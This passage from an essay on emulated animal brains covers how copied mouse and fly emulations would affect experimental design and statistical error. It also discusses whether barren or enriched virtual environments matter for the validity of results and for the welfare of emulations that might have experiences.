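The strongest practical argument for animal emulations is that they could replace living animals. Harvard Political Review describes the hope that scientists could control virtual experiments very precisely and study thousands of virtual animals instead of dozens of real ones. It also concedes that virtual research would not address the objection that animals are too different from people.

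Sandberg has pointed out that researchers cannot replace animal tests with emulations until the emulations are accurate, and that making them accurate will probably require tests on animals. Mapping a brain destroys it, and recording from thousands of single neurons is invasive. Emulations would reduce the use of animals later, when a laboratory could copy one emulation as often as it liked, although a thousand copies of one mouse begin to resemble the single-case study that Würbel imagined.

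This argument is also in tension with the sceptical one. The more closely an emulation works like a living mouse, the better it can substitute for one, and Sandberg wants to protect emulations because of that same resemblance. Some research avoids the difficulty. For example, a test of whether a drug damages the liver may need only a model of liver cells, which nobody expects to suffer. But a study of anxiety needs a subject that responds to threats as an anxious mouse would. People who believe that such an emulation feels nothing will have to explain what the living mouse has that the emulation lacks.

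## How the conflict would arise in a virtual environment

Nobody has tested either argument about laboratory cages on an emulated animal, because none exists. Applying the arguments to emulations therefore means reasoning from animal experiments and from the fly models built so far. Any claim about an emulated mouse's welfare also depends on whether the emulation would have experiences.

### A thousand copies of one mouse

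Suppose a researcher has an emulated mouse, a virtual plus-maze and software that uses no random numbers. The researcher copies the mouse and gives one copy a simulated drug. The drugged copy spends 47 seconds on the open arms and the other spends 40. Only the drug differed between the two runs, so it added exactly 7 seconds to the time this mouse spends on the open arms of this maze.

No experiment on living animals can show how the same mouse would have responded both with and without a drug. IEET calls a perfect software copy of an animal "the ideal lab animal", and it would be ideal for internal validity because researchers could give the drug to one copy and withhold it from an identical one.

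If the researcher runs another 999 pairs, each will also show 7 seconds, and so will any pair run by another laboratory that downloads the same files. Würbel imagined this limiting case, which no animal laboratory can reach. Reproducibility is perfect, but the agreement between laboratories shows only that the files copied correctly. The thousand pairs are repeated measures of one case, so even thousands of copies of one mouse could not replace a dozen real mice.

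Adding randomness to a simulation makes the runs differ but does not add individuals to the sample. For each experiment in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues ran 30 one-second simulations of their fly model, with randomly timed signals to the stimulated neurons. All 30 used the wiring of the same fly, so averaging them describes that fly's wiring more precisely but provides no information about how flies differ.

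Other researchers have since used the same model. *Connectomic analysis of taste circuits in Drosophila* and *From perception to valence*, two studies of taste, each ran it with 30 one-second trials. Agreement with the original simulations would not be a replication in a new animal, because all three papers simulate the same brain. This is no criticism of the two studies' conclusions, since both also report other work.

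### Six brains and four worlds

The variance formula for laboratories also works for emulations, with brains and virtual worlds taking the place of buildings. Suppose the drug adds 6 seconds on average, and its true effect varies with a standard deviation of 3 seconds from one mouse brain to another and 2 seconds from one world to another. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. With b brains, each tested in all of w worlds, the variance of the estimated average effect is

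9/b + 4/w

if we ignore any joint interaction, meaning an effect peculiar to one brain in one world. The number of copies does not appear in the formula. The table compares ways of using 24 pairs, each with one treated and one control run.

| Design | Brains | Worlds | Standard error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 copies of one pair | 1 | 1 | 3.6 |
| One brain in many worlds | 1 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Many brains in one world | 24 | 1 | 2.1 |
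| Every brain in every world | 6 | 4 | 1.6 |
| A different brain and world for each pair | 24 | 24 | 0.7 |

In the last design no brain or world appears twice, so the variance is (9 + 4)/24.

With one brain in one world, there is about a 5 per cent chance that a drug that increases time on the open arms on average will appear to reduce it. Every copy will then show the same reduction. Adding random input would only hide the problem. If the input made copies differ with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, a thousand pairs would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.35 seconds either side, and that interval would include the average effect only about 8 per cent of the time.

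The six-by-four design uses the same number of runs as the 24 identical pairs, 48, but has less than half the error. It also shows whether the results differ mainly by brain or by world. Including the joint interaction would not change the comparison much. If the interaction had a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the error would rise from 3.6 to 4.1 seconds for the identical pairs and stay at about 1.6 seconds for the six-by-four design.

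The last design is the most accurate, but it needs 24 scans. If mapping a mouse brain costs around half a billion dollars, in line with the more hopeful estimates, most laboratories will share one brain for years and vary only its surroundings, so their error could never fall below 3 seconds. The worlds would also have to differ in something that changes the drug's effect; four mazes that differed only in their wallpaper would probably count as one.

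*Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* gives some idea of how much brains differ by comparing scans of two fly brains. Only 53 per cent of the connections between cell types in one brain appeared in the other, but over 90 per cent of those with more than ten synapses did. Much of the difference is measurement error, since even the left and right sides of one brain shared only about 60 per cent of their connections.

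*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* argues that the wiring of one fly should be useful for studying any normal fly, except in the mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells. This is a fair defence of using one brain to study a fly's reflexes, but a weaker one for studying a mouse's anxiety, which probably depends more on what the mouse has learned.

Adding more brains and worlds will not remove an error in the software they all share. If modelling choices shifted the drug's effect with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the error of the six-by-four design would rise from 1.6 to 2.5 seconds and stay above 2 however many mice were scanned. The remedy is to vary the model too. Shiu's team did this by making every synapse 30 per cent weaker or stronger, and at least 90 per cent of the model's predictions stayed the same. But when they treated the neurotransmitter glutamate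 as exciting neurons instead of inhibiting them, the predicted inhibitory effect of bitter tastes disappeared.

The cause of conflicting results would be easier to find in emulation research than in animal research. Two animal laboratories may get different results because of a smell or a microbe that nobody recorded, whereas two emulation laboratories could exchange their brain, body and world files one at a time until the difference disappeared.

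### Why the virtual cage would be bare

Most reasons for keeping mice in empty cages would not apply to emulated mice. A virtual nest does not need cleaning, and the software can report what a mouse is doing inside it. A furnished world is also as easy to copy exactly as an empty one, so standardization would no longer be an argument for empty cages.

The remaining reason is the work of building the virtual environment. In the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate environment, which gives the brain enough input for researchers to test it, from a convincing one, which its occupant would find hard or impossible to tell from reality. They thought in 2008 that game software could already provide adequate environments, and that convincing ones might be needed only if the long-term mental well-being of emulated humans or other mammals was at stake. They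 expected that a person could perhaps adapt to a merely adequate environment, but would probably find it confining or unstimulating.

This is close to the reasoning behind the shoe-box cage. The sparse world is the default, and welfare is the only reason given for improving it. If Würbel is right about living animals, there is also a scientific reason to improve it, because an emulated mouse that can learn may develop abnormally in a sparse world.

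Saving computing power is a poor reason to give emulations a bare world, at least human ones. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a world convincing to all the human senses would need several hundred trillion operations a second, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of their estimate for a simple neuron-by-neuron model of a human brain. A mouse brain has about a thousandth as many synapses, so a world of the same quality might add a third or a half to the computing power needed for a simple mouse model. With a more detailed model of the brain, that share would again be tiny.

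Deciding what a mouse needs may be harder. Mice recognize one another by scent, but Sandberg and Bostrom found no work on smell in virtual reality. A mouse also needs bedding it can dig and paper it can shred, which are harder to simulate than a solid box. Warmth might be simple to simulate, because their roadmap suggests giving every object a temperature.

Adding scenery would not usefully enrich a virtual animal's life if its brain model barely used its senses. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a world with invisible taste cues, slices of banana and virtual dust that makes the fly stop and groom. The fly has a visual system, but the company calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

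### What a scan would carry over from the cage

A good virtual world would not necessarily produce a normal mouse, because the animal's housing may already have affected its brain before the scan. *The Toll Route to Structural Brain Plasticity*, a review, reports that several brain regions were larger in adult flies that had spent 19 days in large or mixed-sex populations than in flies kept alone or in single-sex groups. *Insect brain plasticity* cites a similar difference in brain volume between mice from enriched housing and mice from ordinary laboratory conditions.

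The two scanned flies may also differ because of how they lived. One had about 2,600 Kenyon cells, a type of neuron in the mushroom body, on each side of its brain, while the other had 1,917 on the side that was mapped. Protein shortage in larvae can increase the number of one kind of Kenyon cell, so diet may have contributed. Each cell of this kind received fewer types of input in the fly with more Kenyon cells, which suggests that its brain had partly compensated for the extra cells. Differences between scans therefore do not always mean that one brain works better than the other.

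If a laboratory scans a mouse from a barren cage, every copy starts with a brain that developed there. Thousands of emulated mice would then share one animal's upbringing, which would make them both uniform and abnormal. Time in a better virtual world might undo some of the effects, as a week in a field reduced learned fear in Zipple's mice, but effects on early development might be permanent. Giving the donor animal a nest, a shelter and a wheel would cost almost nothing compared with mapping its brain.

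Some living mice seem to be more frustrated when they lose enrichment than when they never had it. If emulated mice have experiences, one scanned from a well-housed mouse and run in an empty world might remember its nest and suffer more than one that never had a nest.

### Passing a test in a bare cage

Modellers have to check an emulation, and the obvious way is to compare its behaviour with that of laboratory mice. Suppose living mice gnaw their cage bars for 20 minutes a night and the emulated mouse does the same. The modeller can reasonably count this as a success, because the emulation is a good copy of a caged mouse. But the match doesn't show whether a caged mouse represents a healthy one, which is a separate question of construct validity.

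The match also does not show that the emulation would behave like a mouse under other conditions. Suppose living mice from barren cages spend 40 seconds on the open arms and those from enriched cages spend 50. An emulation that spends 40 seconds in both cases would pass a test that used only barren housing, even though its reaction norm matches that of living mice only at that point.

A simulation can produce the right behaviour for the wrong reasons in many ways. The worm-driven fly from Tuthill's team walked realistically even though the team had connected its 148 sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random. The team thinks a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's wiring.

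Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field has no standard criteria for evaluating emulations. They want emulations tested on behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances, as well as on predictions of neural activity. A change of housing would be a useful disturbance. A team could adjust its model using data from mice in barren cages, then use it to predict how mice from the same colony behave after a month with nests and wheels. A model that passed this test would be much more credible than one that had only matched more hours of bar-gnawing. Even researchers who do not care about the welfare of emulations would have a reason to build a richer virtual world, because mice in richer surroundings do more things that a model can get wrong.

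### One brain in two worlds

Emulation would allow a cleaner test of housing than any experiment on living animals. Researchers who compare barren and enriched cages have to use different mice, or move the same mouse from one cage to the other and risk carrying over the effects of the first. An emulated mouse could start in the same state in both a barren and an enriched virtual environment. Running it with and without a drug in each environment would show how housing changed the drug's effect on that mouse.

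It would still be only one mouse. If the change varied between brains with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, 24 runs across six brains would give an average change with a standard error of about 1.2 seconds. The comparison would also cover only housing after the scan. To study the effects of rearing, a team would have to scan very young animals and have a model in which brains develop properly, which is much harder.

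Researchers could also separate the parts of enrichment that animal studies usually combine. The studies that Cait and colleagues pooled provide a lot of evidence about running wheels but little about nests. Wheels, nests, deep bedding and warmth can each be present or absent, which gives 16 possible environments. Testing six emulated brains in all of them, with and without a drug, would take 192 runs. This would not settle which environment is normal, because that depends on what the mouse is supposed to represent.

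If emulated mice can suffer, those 192 runs may involve 192 subjects, many of them in worlds chosen because they might be bad. Varying the environment would cost little money but might cause a lot of suffering. Researchers could do fewer runs by testing fewer combinations or by stopping once the answer was clear. Identical repeats are the easiest to give up because they add no information in a deterministic world.

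It isn't clear how to count copies. Cision's *Can software suffer?*, a press release about Sandberg's paper, lists the moral status of multiple parallel emulations among the open questions. If a thousand identical runs amount to a single experience, as someone might argue, varying the worlds would create more experiences than repeating one run, and uniformity would seem kinder. But this does not favour a large uniform experiment over a small one, because the first pair of runs provides all the information. The useful comparison is between two runs in identical worlds, which describe one case, and 48 runs in varied worlds, which describe a population.

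Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, worries that the people running an emulation would control its whole world and could alter its surroundings or return it to a saved point. He doubts that animal-welfare law would help much. The US Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice used in research, and it might exclude emulated ones too. He suggests letting other people sue on behalf of abused emulations and keep part of the damages, though he admits that this would give them a financial incentive to find abuse. Such a system would need a standard for virtual housing, and the legal minimum for a mouse cage would be a poor model for it.

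### A bare test and a furnished home

A plus-maze has to be fairly bare, because a nest on an open arm would change the test. The mouse's housing can still be furnished, since animal laboratories already separate the home cage from the test. Emulation would make this separation easier. A mouse could live for weeks in a furnished environment, take a five-minute test in an empty one and return to the first without anybody picking it up.

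The researcher could also save the mouse's state before the test and start every test from that state, so that the emulated mouse, unlike a living one, wouldn't carry the effects of one test into the next. If the emulated mouse has experiences, though, a copy that goes through a frightening test is still frightened, even if the copy that lives on at home doesn't remember the test.

Saved states would also reduce the computing needed per test to raise mice in a furnished world, because one nine-week upbringing could supply mice for any number of tests. But those mice would share one upbringing as well as one brain, so the experiment would again test only a single case. In the six-by-four design, a careful researcher who thought upbringing mattered would raise each of the six brains in each of four different homes, giving 24 upbringings that each supply one treated and one control mouse.

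Moving a mouse from its home to the test might also cause problems. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that newly started emulations may need time to learn to use unfamiliar bodies. A mouse that freezes in the maze might be anxious, or it might be struggling with legs that respond differently there. Using the same body and physics in both places, and giving the mouse time to settle, should reduce this risk.

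### Where the analogy with cages may fail

Barren housing can cause abnormal development in an emulation only if the emulation runs long enough to develop. Stereotypies take days or weeks to appear in mice, while the fly experiments last one second. Simulating that second takes about five minutes on one processor thread, so simulating a day would take about 300 days. A one-second simulation is too short for barren virtual housing to harm it, although the donor's housing could still affect the result. Faster hardware will make longer simulations practical.

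The emulation also has to be able to learn, and Eon Systems says its emulated fly largely lacks learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger. The welfare argument might depend less on learning than the scientific one does. A mouse emulation with fixed connections might still be frustrated in an empty world if it had experiences and a working drive to build nests.

A simulation may also leave out whatever makes barren housing harmful. One theory attributes stereotypy to weak inhibition in the basal ganglia, but neurons in the model by Shiu and colleagues are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting an inactive neuron has no effect. A mouse model with the same simplification would be poorly suited to studying stereotypy. Much of the harm from bare cages also involves the rest of the body, including cold, tumours and stress hormones. We can infer little from the evidence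 on disease and death about an emulated brain whose virtual body cannot get ill.

An emulated mouse might circle for hours for reasons other than its cage. Eon Systems chose by hand how strongly certain neurons should affect the fly's turning speed. If a modeller set a similar value too high for a mouse, the mouse might circle in any world. If the circling stops when the mouse gets a nest and somewhere to dig, it is more likely to come from the housing. If it continues, it could be a software error or a habit the donor already had, which is a good reason to film the donor before scanning it.

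### When a sparse world is good enough

The best argument for a sparse world is that it makes mistakes easier to find. If a simulated mouse falls over on a flat floor, the fault is in the brain, the body or the connection between them, whereas in a burrow full of shredded paper, the fault might also be in how the paper is simulated. If the mouse has experiences, a badly simulated rich world could also be worse for it than an empty one, for example if a nest passed through its body or burned its feet.

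There is also good evidence that some questions can be answered without a virtual world. Shiu's team gave their fly brain no body and no surroundings, which left it in an environment much emptier than any cage. They stimulated taste neurons and neurons that detect touch on the antennae, and recorded which other neurons responded. They could check 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, most of them on living flies, and 91 per cent were right. That figure is somewhat inflated because it includes a screen in which most types of neuron had no effect. Without the screen it was 84 per cent, which is still impressive.

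A sparse world is reasonable for short tests of a particular circuit, where the brain does not learn and the conclusion is only about that circuit. Researchers should still check the result in more than one brain before applying it to the species. The case for a sparse world is much weaker for an emulated mouse that learns, lives for weeks and is meant to show how a healthy animal responds to an anxiety drug. Researchers who want to keep such a mouse in an empty world should first show that they get the same result in a furnished one. If the mouse might also have experiences, matching results would justify testing it in an empty world but not keeping it there between tests.
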